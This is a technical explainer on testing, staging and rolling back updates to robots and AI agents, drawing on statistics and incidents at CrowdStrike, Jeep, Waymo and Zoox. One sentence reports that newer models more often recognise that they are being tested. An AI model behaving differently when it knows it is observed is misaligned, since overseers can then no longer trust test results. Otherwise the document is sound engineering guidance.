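Bhardwaj reports a much larger reduction in the number of trials for software agents. Sequential testing needed 22 trials where a fixed test used 100. The experiments covered five language models in three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code), with 7,605 trials. A method that compares execution traces detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while tests of success or failure never detected them.

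The method converts each trace into a fingerprint of 14 numbers that describe features such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, and whether it recovered from errors. A statistical test then checks whether the average fingerprints of two sets of runs differ by more than the usual variation between runs. This could reveal that an agent still gives correct answers but has started to take a slower route to them, a change that would not show up in its success rate.

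However, the experiments do not show that fingerprints detect harmful updates. Every agent in the comparison succeeded in every trial, so the other tests correctly scored 0% because there was no decline in success to detect. Bhardwaj planted no regressions in this comparison and says that experiments with planted regressions are still in preparation. The paper also does not describe any deliberate change to the agents between the two sets of runs, so it is unclear what the fingerprints detected. If the agents were the same in both sets, the 86% would be a false alarm rate. The paper also gives the detection rate as 79% in one place and 80% in another.

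Similarly, the saving was 78% because no run failed, so the sequential test always passed after 22 trials, the fewest possible. An agent that sometimes fails would need more trials, as in the example above, where the saving is about half. The tasks were also short, and no robots took part. Four of the five models averaged fewer than 150 tokens (words or parts of words) per trial, far fewer than an agent produces in hours of work.

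Bhardwaj also reports a 100% saving, with 94% detection, from analysing existing traces instead of running the agent again. This cannot work for a new version that has never run, because the recorded traces only show how the old version behaved. Bhardwaj acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that a regression test needs new runs of the candidate version.

Engineers can use old traces to build realistic test cases and to check whether the active version ever broke a rule they plan to introduce. They can also use the traces as the baseline instead of running the old version again. But if the work has changed since the traces were recorded, they cannot tell whether a difference comes from the new version or from the new conditions.

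### Choosing and repeating the tests

A test set that resembles everyday work will contain mostly easy cases. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) bases its tests on what could go wrong. It lists six risks for software in fields such as healthcare: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, leaks of private data, bias, instability after a change, and deliberate misuse. Each risk has its own tests, such as questions with known answers or attempts to extract confidential records. For a robot, the list might include people who come too close, slippery objects and failing sensors. Engineers should also add tests based on every past incident, and report the results for each group separately so that success on 1,000 easy tasks does not obscure failures on 20 dangerous ones.

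Bhardwaj suggests two ways to check whether a test set is good enough. One is to measure how much of the agent the tests exercise. Tests that use only three of an agent's ten tools cannot reveal a fault in the other seven. The other is to damage the agent deliberately, for example by deleting an instruction or replacing its model with a weaker one, and see whether the tests detect the damage. If they don't, they will probably miss a similar fault in a real update.

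Repeated testing weakens the evidence. Suppose developers keep producing slightly different candidates, all worse than the margin allows, and test them one after another until one passes. If each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten will pass is about 40%. Developers may also learn, perhaps without intending to, how to do well on these particular tasks. The final decision should therefore rest on tasks the developers have not seen, and someone should count the attempts.

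Testing many measures at once raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent measures and a 5% risk on each, an unchanged version has a 64% chance of triggering at least one. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence before a result counts as a regression. This reduces false alarms but makes real declines harder to detect.

A non-inferiority test doesn't need the correction for multiple comparisons if the candidate has to pass on every safety measure. A candidate that is too dangerous on one measure has at most a 5% chance of passing that measure, so its chance of passing all of them is also at most 5%. The drawback is that good candidates will need more runs to pass every measure.

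### Unreliable graders

For many agent tasks, such as answering a customer's complaint, no simple program can decide whether a run succeeded. Developers often ask another language model to grade the result, but this grader makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts 90% of good runs and 20% of bad ones. If the true success rate falls from 90% to 80%, the measured rate falls only from 83% to 76%. To detect this smaller fall, engineers need about 566 runs of each version, compared with 215 if the grader made no mistakes.

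More runs do not help if the grader makes different mistakes for the two versions. For example, it may give longer answers higher scores, and the new version may write longer answers. Bhardwaj recommends using fixed checks, such as running the code an agent wrote, wherever possible, and averaging several gradings where a model has to judge. People can also grade a random sample of runs without knowing which version produced them. If their scores show a smaller improvement than the model's, the model's scores are probably biased towards the new version.

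A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026), newer models did this more often than older ones.

### Rare and severe failures

A test without a single failure does not show that failures are impossible. If a failure occurs with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

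highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 runs with no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for misplaced boxes but is far too high for injuries, since a robot that makes 1,000 movements a day could still cause ten injuries a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need 30,000 runs without a failure. Detecting that a new version fails twice as often as the old one, in 2 runs per 1,000 instead of 1, would take about 25,600 runs of each version.

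Engineers can learn more from each run by creating the dangerous situation on purpose. Suppose a person reaches into a robot's path in one movement out of 1,000, and an injury can happen only then. If the robot stops correctly in all 300 staged trials with a dummy, its failure rate in that situation is probably below 1%, and its overall failure rate is probably below 1 in 100,000 movements. These estimates depend on how realistic the trials are, and on whether the engineers have thought of every situation in which the robot could hurt someone.

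Near misses provide evidence before failures occur. If forces close to the limit become three times as common, engineers have reason to expect more forces above it. They cannot assume that severe failures will also triple, because near misses and severe failures may have different causes.

The comparison should account for the severity of failures as well as their frequency. An agent that makes ten small formatting errors is usually preferable to one that deletes a customer's records once, but a count of failures would rank it lower. A single failure as severe as the deletion should stop the comparison until engineers have found the cause, however good the averages are. If they cannot run enough trials to rule out such a failure, they need a runtime limit that prevents it, such as running the agent under an account without permission to delete records.

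## Trying the new version in simulation, in parallel and on part of a fleet

Engineers test a candidate version first where its mistakes do the least harm. They start in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the candidate cannot affect the real world. Next they do a shadow run, in which the candidate receives live inputs and engineers record its outputs while the active version keeps control. In a staged rollout, the owner then installs the candidate on a small part of a fleet and extends it to more of the fleet only if the results are good.

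### Sandbox tests

A robot's sandbox is usually a simulator, while a software agent's is a copy of its files and tools with no connection to the real ones. Engineers begin with normal tasks, since a candidate that fails those needs no further testing. Then they deliberately make the conditions worse. Qin and colleagues' prototype adds noise, delays and tool failures, and also runs tests meant to provoke unsafe behaviour or stress permission limits.

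| Disturbance | Robot arm | Software agent | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The camera places a part a few millimetres from its true position | A customer's message contains a wrong order number | The candidate acts on a doubtful input without checking it |
| Delay | Position readings arrive a tenth of a second late | A payment tool takes a minute to answer | The candidate repeats an action that has already worked |
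| Tool failure | The force sensor stops sending readings | The calendar returns an error | The candidate carries on as if the tool had answered |

Even a short delay matters when a machine is moving. An arm that moves at half a metre a second travels 5 cm in a tenth of a second, so if its position readings arrive that late, its software is steering from a position 5 cm behind the real one. Engineers should also combine disturbances, because a candidate may cope with readings that are late or noisy but not with readings that are both.

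Some of these tests can use real equipment. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes three ways to disturb a driverless car's sensor data. Engineers can alter recorded camera and laser data on an ordinary computer, which lets them run many tests in a batch. They can replay the recordings on the car's own hardware and add the disturbances as the data arrives, to see how the software performs at real speed. They can also alter live sensor data while the software runs on the real car.

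Simulators also leave things out. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) notes that most driving simulators lack photo-realism and that nobody knows how well their results carry over to the road. Makers of self-driving cars therefore move from simulation to private tracks, and only then to public roads. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about 30% of participants cited a lack of dynamic simulation, and some who tested control software wanted more precise models of how the vehicle moves.

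Engineers can estimate the gap between simulation and reality by running the current version in the simulator and comparing the results with its record in real operation. If abnormal events occur in 5% of simulated grasps but 12% of real ones, the simulator is missing something important. A close match is reassuring, but only about the way the current version behaves. If the new version grips 40% harder and the simulator treats every part as perfectly rigid, the simulated grasps will look fine even though real parts crack.

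A sandbox test should end at the first severe failure, or when the candidate has completed the planned number of runs. Once the candidate has passed, further runs in the same simulator add little, because they cannot reveal what the simulator leaves out.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the candidate processes live sensor data from the workplace, so it encounters real lighting, clutter and interruptions at their usual frequency. Engineers can see whether it crashes, keeps up with the sensors, or proposes actions that a runtime rule would block. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, shadow runs exposed unstable retries that sandbox tests had missed, although the "live" inputs were simulated.

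The candidate must have no way to act. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with a mode that electronically separates the self-driving system from the actuators but leaves the sensors and computers on, so the driving software can run in "ghost mode" without moving the car. The candidate also needs its own share of computing power, or it may slow down the version in control.

Car makers also use shadow runs to collect data. According to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023), Tesla was the first to propose a "shadow mode" for selecting data on mass-produced cars. This kind of software looks for events such as conflicting detections of an object from two cameras, or an obstacle ahead that the system does not try to avoid. The recordings help engineers train and test later versions, but collecting them does not show whether a given candidate version is fit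 to install.

The main limit of a shadow run is that the candidate's actions are never carried out, so the run can't show how the candidate would respond to their effects. Suppose a candidate for a driverless car would steer 3 cm too far to the right every second. Because the active version is driving, the car stays in the middle of the lane, and the record shows the same 3 cm difference each time. The record would be the same whether the candidate, once in control, would correct the drift and keep the car only slightly off centre, or would let it build up to 90 cm after half a minute.

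Engineers call this an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the candidate's outputs affect what it receives next, so its errors can build up as they would on the road.

An open-loop test can also make harmless differences look serious. Suppose two versions of a coding agent receive a request to fix a bug. The active version first opens the test file, while the candidate would have opened the program. The candidate then receives the active version's history, so it has to continue from a choice it did not make. After 20 steps the two versions may disagree about almost everything, even though each would have fixed the bug on its own. The first difference in each task is therefore the easiest to interpret, and engineers should count later ones separately.

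### Continuing from a recorded scene

To find out what would have happened after the candidate's decisions first differed from the active version's, engineers can rebuild the recorded scene in a simulator and let the candidate take over at that moment. If the candidate brakes earlier, the simulated car slows down, and the next simulated camera image shows the result.

Other road users are harder to simulate. If they repeat their recorded movements, a car behind may hit the candidate's car when it brakes where the recorded car did not. The simulator can let them react instead, but the result then depends on how well engineers have modelled human drivers.

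*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses past driving to judge a new release. To predict the release's collision rate, the company combines observed collisions and near misses with simulations of how similar events could have turned out. It compares the prediction with human drivers' record and with earlier releases. The general approach is common. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies, found that testers repeatedly used data from operation to add scenarios and regression tests.

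Recorded drives contain only the situations that earlier versions got into. If the old version always waited for a wide gap in traffic, the records contain few narrow gaps, and a new version that enters narrow gaps may fail in them. Engineers have to create these situations some other way.

The robotaxi company Zoox (2026) replays fleet recordings through its latest software, including rare and dangerous events in greater proportion than they occur on the road. A separate program searches invented scenes for the conditions most likely to cause a collision, and engineers weight the results by how often the fleet meets such conditions. According to The Robot Report, Zoox also turns each unexpected event on the road into many simulated variations.

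Zoox's testers use a closed course to stage scenes that are hard to simulate and rare in the recordings. They also inject faults into the software and hardware to see whether the vehicle still reaches a safe state. The software then drives converted test cars while a human driver watches. The company can clear it for driverless use only after this stage.

Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that the company started with a small driverless fleet and compared its results with the predictions. Zoox now has 3 million miles of real driving, which one of its vice presidents said gives quite high confidence in the predictions. That distance is enough to test a prediction about minor collisions but much too short to test one about deaths, which are far rarer even among human drivers. Zoox also chose its own safety targets and methods, and Axios points out that publishing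 them is not an independent certification.

### Stand-ins for emails and purchases

A software agent in a shadow run must not send duplicate emails or make duplicate purchases, so engineers have to replace each tool that changes something with a stand-in that records the request and returns a realistic answer. Kim and Kang tested the GitHub connector this way.

For file and database changes, the stand-in can be a temporary copy that keeps the candidate's edits, so when the candidate later reads a file it has changed, it gets its own version rather than the active agent's. Emails can go to a mailbox that only the engineers can open, and purchases to a test shop that returns an order number without charging anyone.

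The replies the candidate receives need as much care as the recording. If the test shop accepts every order, engineers never learn what the candidate does when a card is declined or an item is sold out. Email is harder, because the candidate's messages aren't delivered and so nobody replies to them. Engineers can reuse the reply that the active version received only if both versions asked the same question. Otherwise, someone has to write a reply, or the comparison for that task ends there.

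Some tools that seem read-only also change things. Opening a message may mark it as read, and a search may cost money or use up a daily allowance. It is safest to give the candidate no credentials for real payments, messages or edits. If engineers have overlooked a tool, the candidate's call to it then fails instead of, for example, placing a real order.

Engineers should end a shadow run immediately if the candidate reaches a real tool or slows the active version. Otherwise, they can stop once the candidate has been tested on every kind of situation on their list and a person has reviewed each first difference that concerns safety. A longer shadow run will include more unusual inputs, but it will never show how the candidate handles its own mistakes.

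### The first robots in a fleet

In a staged rollout, the candidate is in control and its mistakes have real consequences, so the owner limits how many it can make. Favarò and colleagues describe rollout windows for each part of Waymo's fleet and each city, under a plan fixed before the release. Extra monitoring at the start shows whether the cars perform as predicted. Waymo can also cap the fleet's total mileage and divide it unequally between cities. For example, it may approve a release for rain but allow fewer miles in a city where the rain is heavier and there is less evidence about how the cars handle it.

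The first sites should have trained staff nearby, a safe place for the robot to stop and a tested way to restore the old version. Such sites tend to be easy, though, and a trial on ten robots in a bright, tidy warehouse provides little evidence of how the new version will work in a crowded one with a wet floor. Before installing it on most of the fleet, the owner should therefore try it on a second group that includes every hardware model and some of the most difficult sites.

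The waiting time should cover at least one full cycle of the work, including night shifts, weekly deliveries and battery changes. Some faults also take time to appear. A program that fails to release memory may run normally for two weeks and then halt. A hundred robots running for three days would complete as many tasks as ten robots running for 30 days, but would not reveal that fault.

Owners should write the stop rules before the rollout, before anyone has a reason to explain away a bad result. They might pause the rollout after a single serious failure, or when abnormal events are clearly more common than on robots still running the old version. Those robots are a fair comparison because they are working on the same days. A robot that stops reporting should count as a failure until someone has checked it, since a crashed machine cannot report its crash. Favarò and colleagues report that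 single events at Waymo have blocked a deployment or restricted one already under way.

### What ten robots can show

Suppose an owner has 1,000 robots that each do 100 tasks a day, and a new version causes one serious failure per 10,000 tasks. Ten robots running the new version complete 7,000 tasks in a week. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one that week is about 50%. By the rule of three, raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 tasks, or 30 days with the same ten robots.

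| Robots with the new version | Expected serious failures a day | Chance of at least one in a week | Time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 50% | 30 days |
| 100 | 1 | 99.9% | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 10 | Almost certain | About a third of a day |

A week without failures on ten robots is therefore weak evidence that the new version is safe. A single failure wouldn't prove that it is less safe than the old version. If the old version fails once in 100,000 tasks, ten robots running it would have about a 7% chance of a failure in the same week. The owner should still pause the rollout after one failure, because a pause disrupts little work while only ten robots run the new version.

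The first failure comes after 10,000 tasks on average, however many robots share them. Releasing to a small group first reduces the number of failures that follow before anyone reacts, but does not prevent the first one. If the owner takes a day to notice the problem and stop the release, a full release causes about ten more failures, while a group of ten robots causes 0.1. Staging is even more useful against a fault that strikes every machine at once, because the fault appears immediately in the first group and the rest of the fleet never receives it.

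Trying a new version on part of a fleet is least useful for faults that appear only in unusual conditions. In July 2026 Zoox recalled the software on 105 robotaxis because it might fail to detect heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covers software installed since 23 April, 12 weeks earlier. A small fleet may drive for months without meeting thick smoke, so staging smoke on a closed course would be a quicker test than waiting.

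### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the Windows kernel and looks for signs of an attack. Before July 2024, the company released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent out new detection rules separately, without these stages, because it wanted to respond quickly to new attacks.

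On 19 July 2024, a set of new rules from CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for this kind of rule listed 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

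The tests had missed the mismatch because they also accepted anything in the 21st position. A separate checking program approved the new rules because it, too, expected 21 values. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company relied on this check, on a stress test from March and on the success of four earlier releases. But none of those releases had used the faulty part.

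CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, which protected computers that connected later. By then the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). Airlines, banks and hospitals were still disrupted when the company published its review five days later.

Staging would probably have prevented most of this. The crash came the next time Windows sent a common kind of internal message, so it would have shown up quickly in a small first group. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing new rules to successively larger groups, waiting after each step and returning to the old rules if problems appear. It also now tests every new set of rules before release and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

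### The Jeep update of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, owners of Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids began installing a software update sent over the mobile network. Some of the vehicles suddenly lost power while driving, according to *24,000-Plus Jeep Wrangler 4xe PHEVs Recalled for Software Update Issue*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) traces the fault to incomplete communication between the unit that connects the vehicle to the network and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor could restart on the road without warning the driver.

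The recall covers 24,238 vehicles, and the maker believes all of them have the defect. By 14 October the regulator had received more than 200 complaints. The maker knew of no accidents or injuries.

The recall report does not state whether the maker released the update in stages. Owners had to click on a message to accept it, which spread the installations over time, but a staged rollout also requires someone to examine the early results before offering the update to more people.

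The report allows a rough estimate of what a first group could have shown. In the first five days, the maker received 235 customer, field and service records that might concern the fault. If each came from a different recalled vehicle, about 1% of those vehicles produced one. At that rate, a first group of 1,000 vehicles might have produced up to ten in the same period. That would be enough to stop the rollout if the stop rule classed a loss of drive power as serious and someone linked the records to the update. A count of processor restarts, sent automatically by the vehicles, would probably have revealed the problem sooner.

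Neither update involved an AI agent, and both caused breakdowns that users noticed at once. Subtler faults, such as a robot gripping slightly too hard or an agent sometimes sending a file to the wrong person, may go unnoticed in a small group for much longer.

### When waiting is dangerous

A staged rollout leaves most of the fleet on the old version. If the update fixes a known danger, those robots go on causing harm during the trial.

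Suppose now that the old version causes one serious failure per 10,000 tasks, and the new version should fix this. The owner wants 95% confidence that the new version fails less often. By the rule of three, this takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure. Meanwhile, the expected number of failures among the other robots is:

3 × robots on the old version ÷ robots on the new version

| Robots in the trial | Length of the trial | Expected failures among the other robots |
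|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 days | 297 |
| 100 | 3 days | 27 |
| 500 | Just over half a day | 3 |

Starting with a very small group is cautious for an ordinary update, but it is the most harmful choice for an urgent fix. Updating half the fleet at once, however, risks a widespread failure like the CrowdStrike outage. The owner can reduce both risks by installing the fix on a few robots for an hour or two, to rule out an immediate breakdown, and then moving to a large group. The sandbox tests should still come first, since many take only minutes.

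Operators may also be able to remove the danger without installing anything. Zoox may restrict, pause or ground its fleet while it reduces a risk, and Waymo can suspend all or part of its service. An owner of the Universal Robots arms that accepted remote commands at the wrong time could keep the network ports closed while testing the corrected software. These measures give engineers time for a normal trial, but some work is lost. They are harder to use when people depend on the machine, such as a powered wheelchair.

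Owners should judge the urgency of each update separately. CrowdStrike released all its detection rules quickly because some of them respond to new attacks. But the rules that crashed 8.5 million devices were routine ones, meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Releasing them to a small group for a few hours first would have done little harm.

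## Preparing and carrying out a return to the old version

Engineers should test a rollback before they install the candidate, so that they don't discover during a failed update that the old version no longer works. After a failed update, the robot may have stopped in an awkward position, and the database may be in a format that the old version cannot read. The new version may also have broken the rollback procedure, as version 1.3 of the grasping skill would by skipping the alignment check that the procedure relied on.

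A candidate has recovery compatibility if the system can still stop safely, fall back or restore the old version when the candidate fails. To test this, engineers install the candidate on a spare robot or a copy of the agent and run it until it has changed some stored data. They then roll back and check that the old version can do its normal tasks. They repeat the test under worse conditions, such as cutting the power halfway through the installation or starting the rollback while the gripper holds a part. These rehearsals are good at exposing a broken procedure, but they cannot prove that a procedure is reliable. By the rule of three, even 20 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15%.

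For software agents, AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* similarly recommends rehearsing the rollback every quarter and restoring an agent's earlier behaviour in under five minutes. It gives no data to support either figure. An update can break the rollback between rehearsals, so engineers also need to test the rollback with each candidate update. For a robot, they should time the stop separately from the restoration, because five minutes may be fine for reloading software, but an arm pressing against someone has to stop at once.

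AWS also advises teams to return to a version they have explicitly marked as good, which may not be the previous one. If a team installed one update on Monday and another on Tuesday, it had only a day to find faults in Monday's version.

### What has to be restored

Restoring every old file can cause new damage, because it also undoes changes made since the update that had nothing to do with it.

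| Part of the system | Preparation | What can go wrong if engineers simply put the old copy back |
|---|---|---|
| Code and model weights | Keep the old files on the machine, with their digests | The supplier has retired the old hosted model |
| Settings and rules | Save them as a set with the version that used them | The old set lacks a safety limit that someone has since tightened |
| Calibration | Store it separately from the software | The old measurements do not fit a joint that a technician has replaced |
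| Database | Keep its format readable by both versions | The backup erases every order received since the update |
| Agent memory | Mark each entry with the version that wrote it | The agent forgets what users have told it since the update |
| Credentials | Record which keys and permissions came with the update | The old version has a key that no longer works |
| Unfinished tasks | Log each completed step | The old version repeats a payment or a movement |
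| Pose and load | Choose a safe position and a way to reach it | The arm drops its load or swings towards an old target |

Database changes often make a rollback impossible. Suppose a delivery robot stores each address in one field, and the new version splits it into street and city. If the update deletes the original field, the old version cannot find any addresses. Engineers can avoid this by making the change in stages. They add the new fields but keep the old one, and the new version fills in all three. Either version can then read every address, including those that arrived after the update. Engineers delete the old field only when they no longer expect to roll back.

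After a rollback, the entries that the new version wrote to an agent's memory may include both a mistaken lesson, such as "customers do not need to confirm refunds", and a true fact, such as a customer's new phone number. If engineers keep all the entries, the old version may follow the mistaken lesson, but deleting them all would lose the phone number. Engineers can instead set the entries aside and restore the ones that someone has checked.

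Many agents also search their memories by comparing lists of numbers that a model computes from the text. Numbers from two different models are not comparable, so if the update changed the model, the old version may retrieve the wrong memories. Engineers should keep the original text so they can recompute the numbers.

Engineers should withdraw any permission that only the new version needed. If the new version may have leaked a key, they should revoke that key and give the old version a new one.

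### Effects outside the system

Engineers also have to deal with what the new version has already done. They can fully reverse some actions, such as by restoring an edited file from a copy before anyone has used the edited version. For other actions, they can only compensate by taking a second action that makes up for some of the harm. For example, a refund returns a customer's money but not the time they spent waiting for a delivery. Some effects cannot be undone at all, such as an injury, a smashed part or a stranger having read a private file.

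An action can become harder to reverse as time passes. If an agent creates a public repository by mistake, the owner can make it private a second later with little harm, but after an hour someone may have copied it. Owners can keep more actions reversible by delaying their effects, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or moving files to a recycle bin before deleting them.

Databases handle a related problem with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. An agent that books a trip cannot work this way, because the airline, the hotel and the railway each confirm a booking separately. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies an older database technique called a saga to teams of language-model agents. Each step has a compensating step that undoes it, so if the train is full, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. *STRATUS*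 (2025) describes agents that repair faults in cloud services. If a repair makes the service worse, the agents undo it before they try another.

These methods help most when a task fails while it is under way, but a software rollback may come after the new version has finished hundreds of tasks that all looked successful. To find the tasks that need correcting, engineers need a log that links each outside action to the version that took it and to a way of reversing or compensating for it. Each correction needs its own identifier so that a rollback that is interrupted and restarted doesn't issue the same refund twice. Compensation can also fail, for example if a hotel's cancellation deadline has passed. Agents should therefore take irreversible steps last, after every check that might stop the task.

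### Two slots and a switch

The safest way to keep an old version available is to leave it on the machine. In a two-slot system, the active version runs from one storage area, or slot, while the installer writes the new version to the other. If the power fails during installation, only the unused slot is damaged, and the robot restarts with the old version.

Switching versions means changing a small setting that determines which slot the machine starts from. The boot loader, the program that runs first when the machine is turned on, counts the new version's attempts to start. If the new version has not confirmed that it is working after, say, three attempts, the boot loader goes back to the old slot. This works even if the new version crashes too early to report anything.

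Two slots need twice the storage, which can matter for a model with many gigabytes of weights. They also protect only what is stored in them. Both versions usually share one database, and a small motor controller may have room for only one copy of its firmware. An update that also changes this firmware needs a separate way to restore the old copy.

The whole procedure then has seven steps:

1. Before the update, keep the old version loadable and confirm its digest.
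2. Install the candidate in the other slot.
3. Change stored data only in ways that both versions can read.
4. If the candidate fails, stop new tasks and bring the machine to a safe state.
5. Switch to the old slot and restore the matching settings and credentials.
6. Verify that the old version is running and can do a simple task before it resumes normal work.
7. Keep the failed version, its execution traces and the reason for the rollback.

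The last step helps engineers find the fault. It should also include marking the failed version as rejected, or an automatic updater may reinstall it the same night.

### An arm that is holding something

Step four takes the most care when a robot arm is carrying a load. Suppose the arm holds a 5 kg part 0.8 metres out from its shoulder joint. The motor there has to supply an extra 5 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 39 newton-metres of torque (turning force) to hold the part up. The current controller supplies that torque, but a controller that has just started may calculate the torque for an empty gripper. If the joint sags by one degree for every 10 newton-metres of missing torque, the arm will sag by about four degrees and the part will drop more than 5 cm, which is enough to crush a finger underneath it.

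A newly started controller may have an old target position in its settings and immediately move the arm there. If the gripper needs a continuous signal to stay closed, it can release the part during even a short gap between one controller stopping and the other starting.

A robot arm that is holding a part should put it down before switching back to the old software. The arm first slows to a halt, then lowers the part onto a surface that engineers chose in advance and opens the gripper. A force sensor confirms that the gripper is empty. The software changes only after the arm has moved to a resting position and the brakes have locked its joints. The old controller starts by reading the actual joint angles and setting them as its target, so that it doesn't command the arm to move. Once people are out of the arm's reach, an operator releases the brakes and tries a slow movement, then a test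 grasp.

These steps require a trustworthy way to move the arm. If the new version is unstable, it should not be used to lower the part. A simple trusted controller, like the one in the Simplex architecture, or an operator with a handheld control panel could lower it instead. If neither option is safe, the brakes can hold the arm in place while people support the load and remove it by hand. This works only if the gripper stays closed without power, which also needs to be checked before installation.

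Some machines cannot simply stop where they are during a rollback. A drone has to land before its flight controller changes, and a two-legged robot has to sit down or hang from a support.

### Deciding that the new version has failed

Some events justify an immediate stop, such as an injury, a dropped load, an attempt to use a forbidden tool or a loss of contact with the robot. For more gradual problems, engineers need a rule for deciding whether the new version is worse or the failures are due to chance.

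In the gripper example, abnormal grasps rise from 5% to 18%. Wald's sequential test can check for this rise while the robot works. Each abnormal grasp adds ln(0.18 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 1.28 to the running score, and each normal one changes it by ln(0.82 ÷ 0.95) ≈ −0.147. With the earlier example's error rates of 5% for false alarms and 10% for misses, the rollback starts if the score reaches 2.89, and the new version passes if the score falls to −2.25.

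Three abnormal grasps in a row are enough to trigger the rollback, and 16 normal ones in a row are enough to clear the new version. If the true rate is 18%, the average length of the test is approximately:

[0.9 × 2.89 − 0.1 × 2.25] ÷ [0.18 × 1.28 − 0.82 × 0.147] ≈ 22 grasps

About four of those 22 grasps will be abnormal. The real average is a few grasps higher, because the last abnormal grasp usually takes the score somewhat past the limit. That is too many abnormal grasps to allow where one could hurt someone.

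The test is designed to end once, so it needs adjusting for permanent use. It takes about 26 grasps to clear an unchanged version, so a robot that makes 1,000 grasps a day and restarts the test each time would run about 38 tests and raise about two false alarms a day. Operators would soon start to ignore the alarms. Raising the trigger to 9.1 would reduce false alarms to about one every ten months, but the test would then need about 72 grasps on average to detect the same change. An owner might use the lower trigger for the first days after an update and the higher one afterwards.

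AWS recommends letting either a person or an automatic alarm start the rollback. For a software agent with no task in progress, an automatic switch is usually harmless. For a robot, it makes more sense to automate the stop, then have the software or an operator confirm that the robot is in a safe state before switching controllers.

### When the monitor itself crashes

The program that watches the new version can also fail. In *ICAN-DEPLOY*, Qin and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm, putting each new version through a trial with five performance checks. In 50 trials, they made the checking program crash at one of the first four checks by having it divide by zero. Their software has a guard that catches any such error and cancels the new version before reporting the problem.

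With the guard, all 50 trials ended with the old version in place. Without it, all 50 left the new version selected for use, even though its trial had ended and nobody had approved it. A programmer can easily make this mistake, because the software correctly recorded each trial as failed but never undid the change.

The test covers only one kind of crash. The guard is part of the same program, so it would not run if the robot lost power or the operating system shut the program down. Qin and colleagues keep a trial's status only in working memory and accept a restart during a trial as an exception because trials are short. A boot loader that returns to the old slot by default would handle such a restart. The researchers also checked only which version the software had selected. They did not report what the arm was holding or whether it could have changed controllers safely.

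Each 30-second trial in the researchers' main experiment included only five grasps. After five grasps, the sequential test above could reject a new version but not approve one.

### Attackers who want the old version

Attackers can also benefit from the ability to reinstall an old version. Suppose version 9 of a robot's software let anyone on the network move the arm, and version 10 fixed this. Version 9 still has a valid signature from the maker, so an attacker who can get a robot to reinstall it can use the old flaw again without stealing a key or changing a file. To prevent this, many devices refuse any version with a lower number than the one they have. The Update Framework applies the same rule to its signed lists.

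A strict rule of this kind also stops the owner from reinstalling an older version. If the robot starts dropping parts after the update to version 12, the owner cannot return it to version 11, even though version 11 is secure.

One solution is to set a minimum allowed version separately from the current one. With a minimum of 10, the robot accepts versions 10 and 11 but never 9. It should keep this number in protected memory, where software can raise it but not lower it. If the robot raises the minimum as soon as it installs a security fix, it cannot roll back if the fix turns out to be faulty. If it waits until the new version is known to work, an attacker has longer to reinstall the old version and exploit its flaw.

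The maker can also reissue old code under a new number, for example by signing the code of version 11 as version 13. Robots accept this as an ordinary update, even if they refuse every downgrade. Reissuing takes longer than switching slots, and the old code must still be able to read any data that version 12 has written. Changing the number inside the package also changes its digest, so the earlier test results no longer apply automatically. The record should state that version 13 contains the code of version 11. Otherwise, an engineer may assume it includes the security fixes from version 12.

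Automatic triggers also need protection, because outsiders who can fake abnormal events, for example by sending false sensor readings, can force a whole fleet back to an older version. If every older version has a serious security flaw, the maker has to add the fix to the old code and test the result as a new candidate. Until that is ready, the owner may have to stop using the robot or disconnect it from the network.

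### When no version is good enough

Waymo faced a similar shortage of good versions to return to in November 2026, though attackers didn't cause it. Its driverless taxis kept entering closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's earlier software had done the same.

Waymo describes the first set of incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Either the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

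Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. According to NHTSA, every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the software by 29 June.

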